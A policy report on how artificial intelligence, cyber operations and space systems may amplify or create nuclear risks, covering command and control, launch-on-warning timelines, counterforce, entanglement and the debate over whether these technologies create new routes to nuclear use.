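# Emerging technologies as amplifiers of nuclear risk: how AI, cyber and space systems bear on deterrence

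## Nuclear deterrence and the systems it depends on

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening the attacker with retaliation it would find unacceptable. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all of them rely on some version of that threat. To retaliate, a government needs weapons that survive the first strike, a way of knowing that an attack is coming or has landed, and working communications with the people who would fire back. Much of this depends on satellites, radars, computers and radio links. Artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations and space weapons can therefore affect the risk of nuclear war even when they are not part of a nuclear weapon, because they can change how well that equipment works and how much leaders trust it.

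### Retaliation, counterforce and stability

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The United States divides its force among a "triad" of missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. The silos are fixed, and opponents know their locations. Bombers can leave their bases if the crews get enough warning. Submarines are the hardest to find, so they provide the most reliable means of retaliation. Acton (2013) noted in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that every nuclear-armed state had missile submarines, road-mobile missiles or both, even though mobile weapons are generally less accurate and carry smaller payloads.

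Counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, works against deterrence. Its usual aim is to limit the damage if war seems unavoidable. Early in the Cold War, only a nuclear first strike could plausibly do this. Acton pointed out that precise conventional missiles might now also destroy some launchers before they fire, and that missile defences might intercept the few missiles that are still launched. A government that fears this combination may act on that fear whether or not it would work.

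The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 why an advantage in striking first is dangerous for everyone. Each side has reason to suspect that the other will strike, and that suspicion is itself a reason to attack first.

Suppose a state would suffer damage F if its opponent struck first, and a smaller damage R, from the opponent's surviving forces, if the state struck first. Let p be the probability the state assigns to an imminent enemy attack, and assume it suffers no damage if it waits and no attack comes. The state then expects less damage from striking first if pF is greater than R, or equivalently if p is greater than R/F. Against a well-hidden submarine fleet, R is nearly as large as F, so the state would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first looked better. If counterforce could cut R to a third of F, any probability above one in three would be enough.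 The opponent can make the same calculation, which raises p on both sides.

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first in a crisis, because neither side would gain by doing so or fears that the other would. Arms race stability is the absence of a similar pressure to build more or better weapons. Acton treats the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state worried about the survival of its weapons might fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build new ones over years. In August 1978, for instance, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them.

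Cold War analysts built elaborate models of nuclear exchanges on roughly the logic above. They could quantify a silo's hardness or a missile's accuracy, but not panic, bad advice or a misread signal. Acton therefore separates "first-strike stability", which concerns the hardware, from crisis stability, which also depends on the people involved. (Pollack, however, used the terms as synonyms in a 2017 talk to American physicists.) Acton also doubts that a frightened state would usually launch everything. He thinks a limited nuclear strike, meant to scare the opponent into backing down, is much more likely.

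"Strategic stability" is harder to define. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms talks, identified three uses of the term. The narrowest is crisis stability plus arms race stability, a wider one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the widest is peaceful relations in general. American officials mostly mean the first. Russian usage is often closer to the second, and some Chinese scholars doubt that the idea fits a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States.

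Scholars also dispute how much the concept explains. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that Schelling's generation misread history. Most historians now trace the First World War to political decisions more than to mobilisation timetables, and evidence that accidents or arms races cause wars is thin. Acton had already conceded most of this to earlier critics. He makes a more modest claim, which is the one that matters for new technologies: politics produces the crisis, and the state of the weapons affects whether a bad crisis turns nuclear.

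### Command and control

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack can deter only if launch orders can reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a government orders nuclear weapons into use or withholds them. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe its governing rule as "always/never". The weapons must always fire when the president orders it, in any conditions, and must never fire otherwise. These requirements conflict, because shortening procedures or giving more people the power to launch makes an ordered launch more reliable but also makes a launch without the president's order more likely.

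The American nuclear command and control system grew piece by piece from the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it comprises 250 separate ground, air and space systems, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that maintaining and replacing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. China's system is simpler and has little Cold War hardware to replace, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises concern that a single strike could disable much of either country's system.

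### From warning to launch

The American launch sequence is the best documented. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, laid out its timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plumes and send the data to command centres |
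| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
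| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option, and the Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity |
| 18–20 | The command centre sends the launch order to the crews |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Silo missiles launch |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to launch |

The satellites detect heat from large rockets taking off, but no warning sensor can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. The radars, at five sites from Alaska to Greenland and Britain, can detect missiles only once they come within about 3,000 miles. The United States seeks agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. But in Blair's timetable, the president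 may already be on the phone several minutes before the radars report. Knight-Boyle (2025) likewise warns in *All the King's Weapons* that a president could order a launch before the ground systems had provided any information.

The first call is an emergency conference. Officers describe the threat, and any advisers who can be reached give their views. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with a list of prepared strikes. The president can choose one, ask for another option if there is time, or wait. No one else has to approve the decision. The president's code card proves identity but does not itself unlock any weapon.

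The order that follows is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need to authenticate the message and unlock the missiles. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody can recall or disarm them after launch.

Blair's figures leave the president about seven minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The flight time is fixed, so the estimates differ because of different guesses about how much of it the other steps take up. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive in half that flight time, which on Blair's schedule would be before the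 president had finished deliberating.

### Launch on warning

This speed particularly serves launch on warning, the option of launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. American officials often prefer the term "launch under attack". The option became possible in the 1960s, when early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that it became more robust with the warning satellites of the early 1970s. It entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

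The usual reason given for keeping a prompt launch option is that silo missiles will be lost if they stay in the ground and the attack is real. Knight-Boyle argues that this "use-it-or-lose-it" position puts pressure on a president to fire. Critics add that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that a leader without a prompt option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can always choose to wait, and that nobody is likely to interpret an ambiguous signal as a surprise all-out attack.

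Nuclear-armed submarines weaken the case for launching quickly, because they could retaliate hours after an attack. But they need an order, and the attack might destroy the people and equipment that would send it. The more fragile a government thinks its command system is, the more reason it will see to launch early, even if its submarines are safe.

### Where the computers and satellites sit

Computers have been part of this chain since the 1950s, when the American air-defence system SAGE linked its direction centres through one of the first computer networks. Today software combines data from satellites and radars and raises an alert when the data cross a preset threshold. Other programs track which forces are ready, display options and their likely consequences, and compose the launch message once a person has decided. Saltini and colleagues stress that none of these programs makes the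 launch decision. They provide decision support, meaning that they sort, interpret or recommend but do not order an action.

The United States already uses AI, broadly defined, in its nuclear command, control and communications system. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, the country uses "classic" rule-based AI to merge early-warning data. Much of the rest of the system is too old to support newer AI.

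Nuclear deterrence relies on satellites both to detect launches and to carry messages. Orders can also travel by telephone line, undersea cable and radio aircraft, and some of the links are commercial. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces, and analysts call this entanglement.

The network's age has given it some protection from cyberattack, because most of the old equipment had no connection to the internet. Knight-Boyle expects its exposure to grow as digital replacements arrive. But even equipment that is offline can be attacked. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged more than 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant after apparently getting in on a USB stick.

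### Four routes to nuclear use

A route to nuclear use is a sequence of events that ends in a nuclear detonation. The route is deliberate when a government decides to use a nuclear weapon and intends the consequences. For example, a state losing a conventional war might explode one small weapon over an enemy airbase to force a ceasefire.

Inadvertent nuclear use results from deliberate acts that affect the opponent in ways nobody intended. For example, one army might jam a satellite to stop the other from aiming its artillery. If the satellite also carries missile warnings, the other government, having suddenly lost part of its warning system, might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming and launch first.

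In an accidental case, a fault or mistake starts the sequence. For example, a failing component could make a warning system show missiles that do not exist, and a leader with six minutes left could order a launch. Such a case is hard to classify because the leader orders the launch deliberately. The Congressional Research Service uses "accidental or inadvertent" for wars that begin this way. The example counts as accidental only because an error triggered it, rather than an act by the opponent.

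The use of a nuclear weapon is unauthorised when it happens without a valid order from whoever holds the authority to give one. For example, the commander of a mobile missile unit who has received launch codes in a crisis might lose contact with the capital and decide alone to use them.

The safeguards work better against some of these routes than others. Knight-Boyle judges that locks, codes and two-person rules make an American launch without an order very unlikely. They do little, however, to stop a properly authenticated order based on a misunderstanding. A crisis can weaken even the stronger protections. Acton observes that dispersing mobile weapons to protect them from attack can raise the chance of accidental or unauthorised launch, especially if leaders also delegate the authority to fire.

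### Which technologies count as emerging

Writers on this subject tend to list emerging technologies without defining the term. *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Arie's study from Japan's defence research institute, names AI, hypersonic weapons and quantum communication, and treats space and cyberspace as "new domains" of warfare. Arie admits that space is hardly new to nuclear forces, which have depended on it since the Cold War. There are now more ways to interfere with space systems.

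The technologies that matter most for nuclear risk are AI, cyber operations and space systems. AI ranges from hand-written rules to programs that learn patterns from data, including language models such as ChatGPT. Cyber operations are intrusions that steal, alter or disable data and the machines that rely on them. Space systems include satellites and the means of attacking them, such as missiles, lasers, jamming and hacking. This report covers drones and hypersonic missiles only where a study includes them. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight.

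## The argument that new technologies amplify old nuclear dangers

All four routes to nuclear use predate machine learning, so many analysts think that AI, cyber operations and space weapons mostly make those routes more likely and seldom create new ones. The idea has no founding text. Its supporters call the technologies threat amplifiers, risk multipliers or an "intervening variable" between a political crisis and its outcome, and they don't all mean quite the same thing.

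Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, gave one of the clearer versions. They looked at machine learning and at autonomy, meaning machines that act without step-by-step human direction, and wrote that the resulting dangers "expand and amplify existing threats". They did not number their premises, but the reasoning needs four:

1. The route existed before the technology did.
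2. Cost, difficulty and human checks kept it unlikely, though never impossible.
3. The technology makes some step on the route cheaper, faster or harder to trace, or it weakens one of the checks.
4. Nothing else changes enough to cancel the effect, such as better defences built with the same technology.

If all four hold, the old route becomes more likely.

The first premise is the easiest to defend, even for cyber operations. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) recounts that President Reagan ordered the Pentagon's first study of cyber vulnerabilities because of *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who hacks into a nuclear command computer. Schneider sorts the nuclear effects of cyber operations into deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accident, and takes the definition of inadvertent escalation from a 1982 article by Barry Posen.

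The second premise comes from computer security. Avin and Amadae assume that no computer system is perfectly secure, so designers add protections until an attack is no longer worth the effort. For example, if two people must act together to arm a weapon, an attacker has to win over two insiders instead of one, and if a computer has no network connection, someone has to reach it physically. Better tools may make an attack worthwhile, which moves the system from "effectively secure" to "effectively insecure" even though its owner has changed nothing.

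This kind of change can be abrupt. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker. Halving its cost from 400 to 200 doesn't make the attack worthwhile, but halving it from 150 to 75 does.

### Weaknesses at home and attacks from abroad

A state can create some of the danger itself by putting machine learning into its own warning, intelligence and command systems. Programmers can read and check a hand-written rule, but they can't check in the same way what a program has learned from large amounts of data. By 2019 researchers knew that an opponent could craft an input, such as a subtly altered image, that reliably made a trained program give the wrong answer. Autonomous systems are also harder to protect, because engineers usually secure a sensitive computer by limiting its functions and connections, and an autonomous system needs many of both.

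Opponents can also use machine learning against a nuclear force that doesn't use it. Avin and Amadae describe two scenarios. In one, a country seeks the ability to monitor or disrupt a rival's nuclear computer systems, and automation helps it sort intelligence, find flaws and avoid detection. In the other, a country tries to influence the officials, officers and potential recruits on whom a rival's nuclear forces depend. They say both scenarios date from the Cold War. Automation lets the attacker do the same things with fewer staff, on a larger scale, and with less chance of being identified and therefore less reason to fear retaliation.

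The influence campaign could raise nuclear risk indirectly, even though one of its possible aims is to make the rival less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with nuclear weapons. Avin and Amadae argue that a government unaware of damage to its nuclear forces may make reckless threats, while one that suspects damage may exaggerate it and strike first.

The edges of the command system caused more concern than its core. Military planners already knew that the core was at risk, had improved its security and were reluctant to install machine learning there. Machine learning is likelier to be used in peripheral systems, such as satellites that relay images and messages, simulators for testing strategies, and even the news networks that inform officials. Entangled systems, which have both nuclear and conventional uses, also get less scrutiny than "nuclear" equipment, and an attacker may not realise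 that they have a nuclear role.

Avin and Amadae do not estimate how much this adds to the risk. They concede that it is hard to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch, and they say a specific account of the cost savings would require classified information, so they offer scenarios instead. The third premise is therefore plausible but unmeasured. The fourth premise gets even less attention. Their table of remedies includes using machine learning to monitor personnel, suppliers and conventional surveillance systems, so they evidently accept that the technology helps defenders as well as attackers.

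### A counter-argument for nearly every argument

Most of the disagreement in the wider literature is about that fourth premise. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, Roberts (2021) reviewed English-language work available by the end of 2020. The review came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Roberts grouped the claims under fourteen possible effects: four in peacetime, four in a crisis and six in war. Several of these effects form opposing pairs.

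| Phase | Question | Pessimistic claim | Optimistic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Will rivals accept mutual restraint? | No, each fears that the others will compete in secret | Yes, eventually, because none can escape being vulnerable |
| Peace | Can states verify treaties? | Less easily, because there is more room for covert activity | More easily, because more activity is visible |
| Crisis | Can leaders tell what the opponent is doing? | Less well, because the opponent can act covertly | Better, because sensors reveal more |
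| Crisis | Can governments signal clearly? | Less clearly, because there is more confusion | More clearly, through more direct channels |
| War | Does striking first look more attractive? | Yes, because targeting improves | No, because forces survive better and retaliation remains possible |
| War | Does nuclear use become more likely? | Yes, because conventional attacks hit entangled systems | No, because leaders have more non-nuclear options |

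Roberts found that "essentially every hypothesis" had produced a counter-hypothesis, and doubted that anyone could settle these debates with so little real data. One exception is leaders' ability to consult and deliberate, for which the review lists only two effects, both harmful: less time and clarity, and more reliance on autonomous systems. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, has since countered that software able to recognise a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think.

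Horowitz also suggests that optimists and pessimists may both be right, at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to overrate it and miss its errors. Later they may distrust it even though it has become reliable. On this view, the same warning software could raise the risk of war in one decade and lower it in another. Horowitz says the evidence to settle this does not yet exist, because states have barely begun to add AI to their nuclear forces.

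Roberts's more basic complaint was that many studies seemed to treat the danger of new technologies as an "input to" the analysis instead of its result. An author might label a technology disruptive, assume that disruption is destabilising, and conclude that the technology is destabilising. Authors also tended to assume, wrongly, that everyone agreed on what stability requires. Calling a technology an "amplifier" can build the same kind of assumption into the analysis, because the word implies that the technology increases risk.

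Five years later, Schneider found similar faults in the writing on cyber operations, too much of which relied on "unfounded hypotheses" about what attackers could do and how leaders would react. Scholars who reason from nuclear theory mostly expect cyber operations to make nuclear use more likely. Those who study actual cyberattacks have found little evidence that they lead to escalation. Their data is better, but most of it comes from situations in which no nuclear forces were under attack.

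Roberts rejected the pessimistic reading of this literature, that governments cannot cope with so many technologies arriving together, because the technologies are maturing at different speeds. Roberts also rejected the optimistic reading, that the major powers see the risks and hold back, because none of them can stand aside if that leaves it exposed. Roberts expected that in a crisis the new technologies would magnify existing sources of instability and create some new ones. They would probably have only a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold, the point at which a state decides to use nuclear weapons, because nothing in prospect promised to eliminate an enemy's ability to retaliate.

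That is a good reason to doubt that a calm government would attempt a disarming strike, but it is less reassuring about the other routes. A leader who launches because of a false alarm isn't counting on destroying the enemy's whole arsenal, and Schelling's reasoning implies that a frightened government might settle for much less than complete success. Roberts seems to allow for some of this, since the review lists unwanted escalation among the main dangers in war.

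### The case that some dangers are new

Other analysts think "amplification" understates the change. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They reported "novel and newly expanded vulnerabilities" in nuclear forces and "new pathways to nuclear weapons use", but also opportunities, including more reliable warning of attacks. The study presents the range of the specialists' views, not a consensus, so some of its most striking ideas come from a single specialist.

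Shaw and colleagues' most original worry is that an opponent could use personal data to pick out large numbers of the people who run nuclear arsenals and deceive, harass or distract them all at once. One author's father was an Air Force meteorologist in Montana in 1969. He usually carried less than ten dollars and ordered from a catalogue at most once a year, so a foreign intelligence service would have struggled to learn much about him. His successors carry smartphones, and data brokers sell information about them. Armed forces screen these people for disloyalty and vulnerability to blackmail, but Shaw and colleagues argue that this screening treats a person's weaknesses as independent of anything an opponent does.

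Shaw and colleagues place two developments under new pathways, one of which is the commercial use of space. After adjusting for inflation, a million dollars could put about 15 kilograms into low orbit in 1981 and about 667 kilograms in 2018. SpaceX alone now has more than 8,000 satellites, whereas governments had fewer than 500 in the 1990s. Armed forces increasingly depend on commercial satellites, which gives opponents more reasons to attack them. But a network of thousands of satellites is harder to disable than a few large ones, and Shaw and colleagues count that among the opportunities.

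The other danger is a non-nuclear attack on nuclear forces, and there is a real example. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles from Ukraine's border, with drones launched from trucks parked nearby. The drones reportedly destroyed or damaged aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons.

In their *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable that includes Horowitz and Schneider, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) explain why such attacks might matter. An attacker who could weaken a nuclear force with drones, precise missiles or cyber operations might hope that the victim would hesitate to reply with nuclear weapons. The victim might guard against this by preparing to launch on warning or by giving field commanders authority to fire. Trinkunas and Lin add that these technologies are spreading to more countries, which complicates a theory of deterrence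 built for two countries. They also expect the technologies to rush leaders into relying on mental shortcuts, though this sounds more like an old weakness made worse than a new danger.

The roundtable's contributors are mostly pessimistic, but Trinkunas and Lin also present the opposing case. A defender can feed false data to an attacker's sensors or replace a few vulnerable satellites with many small ones. Precise conventional weapons let a leader respond without using nuclear weapons. Ukraine and Russia have fought with drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles, and by early 2026 none of this had led to nuclear escalation. That is only one war, but it counts against the idea that a nuclear power attacked in new ways will quickly resort to nuclear weapons.

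### Telling "amplified" from "new"

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) has asked whether military AI introduces new nuclear risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation. If it worsens existing risks, governments can strengthen the precautions they already have, but new risks may need different precautions.

An obvious test is whether the route existed before the technology and, if so, whether the technology has changed only how likely, cheap or fast that route is. In a probability model, an amplifier would multiply an existing term, while a new route would add a term.

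Any danger can seem old if it is described vaguely enough, or new if it is described in enough detail. A leader in the 1950s could have launched because of false information, but not because of a computer-generated video of a general. It helps to list the points at which someone could stop the sequence of events leading to a launch and ask whether existing safeguards still work there. If they do, the technology has amplified an old danger. If a safeguard no longer works because it was designed for a different kind of attack, the danger is, for practical purposes, at least partly new.

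False alarms of missile attack are an existing danger, and it isn't yet clear whether using machine learning to detect launches would increase or reduce it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Horowitz points out that the system involved no machine learning. Machine learning could make such errors more likely, because designers have no record of real nuclear attacks and would have to train the software on simulated ones. An officer who trusted the software too much might also fail to question it. But the software could also reduce false alarms, especially if, as Shaw and colleagues suggest, several different models had to agree. A sceptical officer is still a useful safeguard, provided that the armed forces keep one.

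A mass campaign against nuclear personnel is harder to classify. Intelligence services have long tried to recruit or blackmail individuals, but approaching thousands of people at once, each with a tailored message, would have taken more staff than a Cold War service could plausibly spare. Automation reduces the work needed per person. That is only a change of degree, but it may be large enough to make such a campaign feasible. Avin and Amadae wrote that amplification could make some attacks possible for the first time. Screening each recruit does little against a campaign aimed at everyone already in the job, so this part of the danger is new by the safeguards test. An attacker would still have to get past codes and two-person rules to cause an unauthorised launch.

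Even a new danger may add little to the risk of war. One of the specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed imagined a "digital decimation" that would weaken a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. If it achieved 10 per cent and the damage from retaliation fell by the same proportion, the added temptation to strike first would be very small. In Schelling's comparison, an attacker who previously had nothing to gain by striking first would still have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other side was about to attack for a first strike to be worthwhile. The larger risk is probably that the victim would discover the campaign, not know how far it had spread, and assume the worst.

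Governments can also create a route to nuclear use through their own policies. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review presented the threat of nuclear retaliation as a way to deter cyberattacks. Avin and Amadae objected that deterrence has a poor record against covert operations and that victims often can't be sure who attacked them. A government following this policy could therefore start a nuclear war by mistake, by retaliating against a country that had nothing to do with the attack. This route depends on the nuclear threat as well as on cyber operations, so a later government could close it by withdrawing the threat.

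## How AI, cyber operations and space systems act on deterrence

Most of the dangers that analysts describe arise because a technology changes what one side can find, hit or disrupt, or what the other side fears it can. A government can also create a danger by choosing to threaten nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks.

### Finding hidden forces

States protect nuclear weapons from a first strike mainly by hardening them, as with missiles in concrete silos, or by hiding them, as with submarines and mobile launchers. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argued that the computer revolution had undermined both methods, because more accurate weapons can destroy hardened targets and better remote sensing can find hidden ones.

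Small gains in accuracy have large effects. Suppose half the warheads aimed at a silo land close enough to destroy it. Under the usual statistical assumption about how shots scatter around a target, halving the typical miss distance raises that share to about 94 per cent. A silo's owner can do little about this, so most of the argument is now about concealment.

Mobile launchers survive if the attacker doesn't know where they are. Satellites and drones collect more images than human analysts can examine, and machine learning can search the images for likely launchers. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in this search.

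To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to find and destroy all of the launchers. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 50 launchers, two or three will probably survive, and the chance of destroying them all is about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, that chance rises to about 60 per cent. These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others. They could be too low if a new sensor that exposes one hiding place exposes all of them, or too high if a decoy that works once against the software works every time.

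The attacker would also have to succeed at several other tasks at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns about AI but lists some of the obstacles, such as destroying the victim's submarines and preventing a launch on warning.

Missile defences would then have to intercept whatever survived. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If those chances were independent, three interceptors fired at one warhead would stop it about 91 per cent of the time. Firing three at each of fourteen warheads would use 42 of the 44 interceptors, with only about a one in four chance of stopping every warhead.

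According to pimpale, AI might eventually make interceptors cheap enough for a superpower to afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space. But a rival would notice a project of that size and could build more missiles in response. FPRI describes larger arsenals as one way to offset better tracking, so these technologies may be more likely to cause an arms race than a disarming strike.

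Submarines are the hardest target for an attacker. A Chatham House essay on emerging technologies suggested that underwater sensing might make them less secure in future. A newer and more detailed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI that helps passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offered a real but incremental improvement in detection. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable today, but that finding does not cover countries whose submarines are already easy to hear.

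Militarnyi's *Submarine Survival Could Drop to 5%*, which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*, gives a much more alarming figure from Chinese researchers, who say an AI system could reduce a submarine's chance of surviving a naval conflict to 5 per cent. The system combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radars. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sanchez, because buoys are useful once the hunters have some idea where to drop them, and a missile submarine on patrol relies on nobody knowing which part of the ocean to search.

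Optimists also argue that an arsenal can deter without being safe from attack, because even a small probability of nuclear retaliation is enough to put off an attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* summarises this view for Japan's defence research institute.

The potential victim may not find this convincing. In a World Economic Forum (2018) article, the policy researcher Edward Geist said that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability". A country that believes its rival can see everything may take dangerous precautions, and that belief may well be wrong. Johnson (2021) reports in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures.

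Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. If Chinese planners already exaggerate what American sensors can do, that policy would confirm their fears.

### Entanglement and the warning satellite

A country can also threaten its opponent's nuclear forces without meaning to. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several ways in which nuclear and conventional forces overlap. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead. Some ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons. American satellites that warn of nuclear attack also help defend against conventional missiles. Precise conventional weapons, anti-satellite weapons and perhaps cyber weapons can threaten more of this shared equipment.

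Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and China disables an American warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get past the defences of American bases in the region. American leaders can't observe that purpose, and because they have lost part of their nuclear warning system, they might wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is about to follow. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning".

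Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the loss should worry them. Suppose they put the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 1 per cent before the loss. They believe that an enemy planning such an attack would disable the satellite 80 per cent of the time, and that an enemy with only conventional aims would do so 20 per cent of the time. Losing the satellite should raise their estimate to about 4 per cent. If the war had already pushed the estimate to 10 per cent, the loss should raise it to about 31 per cent.

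The result would be different for a satellite that only warned of nuclear attack, because an enemy with conventional aims would have little reason to attack it. If such an enemy would disable it only 1 per cent of the time, losing it should raise the estimated chance of a nuclear attack from 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Using warning satellites for conventional operations as well therefore makes each attack on them less alarming, because the attacker may have only conventional aims, but it also makes attacks much more likely.

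Leaders who accept the innocent explanation might still feel pressure to act. American strategy includes counterforce attacks to limit the damage from a nuclear war, which require sophisticated sensors and communications, especially against mobile missiles. Acton and colleagues write that Washington might see a "damage-limitation window" closing as it lost this equipment. They expect it would first try to protect what was left, perhaps by attacking anti-satellite weapons deep inside the enemy's territory, or would make nuclear threats, as it already had in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

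A US attack on Russian warning satellites would also be dangerous, because Moscow might respond by beginning the launch sequence for its long-range missiles. It could then fire them at very short notice if it lost its ground radars too, or if those radars detected an attack. Acton and colleagues think Russia might even answer conventional attacks on its nuclear forces with a limited nuclear strike.

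Entanglement can seem useful to the country that practises it. China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional missiles, because the United States might then feel freer to attack the conventional ones. But entanglement deters such attacks only if the opponent knows which systems overlap and takes the danger seriously. Acton and colleagues observe that few people in China or Russia regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They argue that this attitude makes escalation more likely, because leaders who discount the risk do little in peacetime to prevent misunderstandings and are quicker to assume the worst in war.

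### Intrusions into command networks

States have long spied on enemy command systems, but disabling one used to require bombs or saboteurs. Hackers might now do it remotely, and according to the Chatham House essay, the victim might not notice until it is too late.

A government that discovers an intrusion will struggle to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage, because both involve getting into the network, staying hidden and learning how it works. Spying software may also accept new instructions later, including instructions to do damage. Acton and colleagues warn that the victim might mistake code designed only to collect intelligence for a weapon. Investigators can often work out what the code has done so far, but not what its owner would have ordered next or whether other copies remain. A claim by the intruder that it was only spying would not resolve the doubt, because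 a saboteur would say the same.

Secret access to a rival's network is also a poor deterrent. A government can parade a missile through its capital and still use it later, but if it proves that it can disable a rival's launch network, the rival will search for the weakness and repair it. Without proof, the rival has little reason to believe the threat.

If a country hides its cyber access to an opponent's missile systems, a crisis may become harder to settle. A country that believes it can stop half of its opponent's missiles from launching will probably take a harder line in negotiations, while the opponent, who thinks its whole arsenal works, sees no reason to give way. The intruder also has a reason to act early, because a routine software update could end its access at any time.

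An argument for such operations is that a leader who could stop a missile without killing anyone might not resort to a nuclear strike. The United States has worked on "left of launch" methods, which aim to disable missiles before they take off. AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends investing in AI for cyber and space defence, partly to reduce the incentive to attack. It adds that the danger of a use of AI depends on what role people keep, how far the system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

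On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each announced that unreleased AI models they were testing had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American government communications, had called for an immediate transition to those standards. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes the NSA as calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

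No link between these weaknesses and nuclear systems has been made public. Military communications generally use cryptography to keep messages secret and to confirm who sent them. If there is a nuclear connection, it may be in the conventional and commercial networks around the core of the command system. Those networks already worried Avin and Amadae more than the core itself. The announcement could also unsettle other governments, which now know that American officials have learned of serious flaws but may not be able to tell whether their own networks contain them. But it also gives defenders a reason to replace vulnerable systems before an attacker finds the same flaws.

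Governments differ in how seriously they take these threats. According to Johnson, Chinese analysts are acutely aware that cyberattacks could threaten their nuclear command system. Russian strategists seem calmer and treat information warfare as an extension of peacetime politics. An intrusion that Moscow considers routine could therefore alarm Beijing or Washington much more than Moscow expects.

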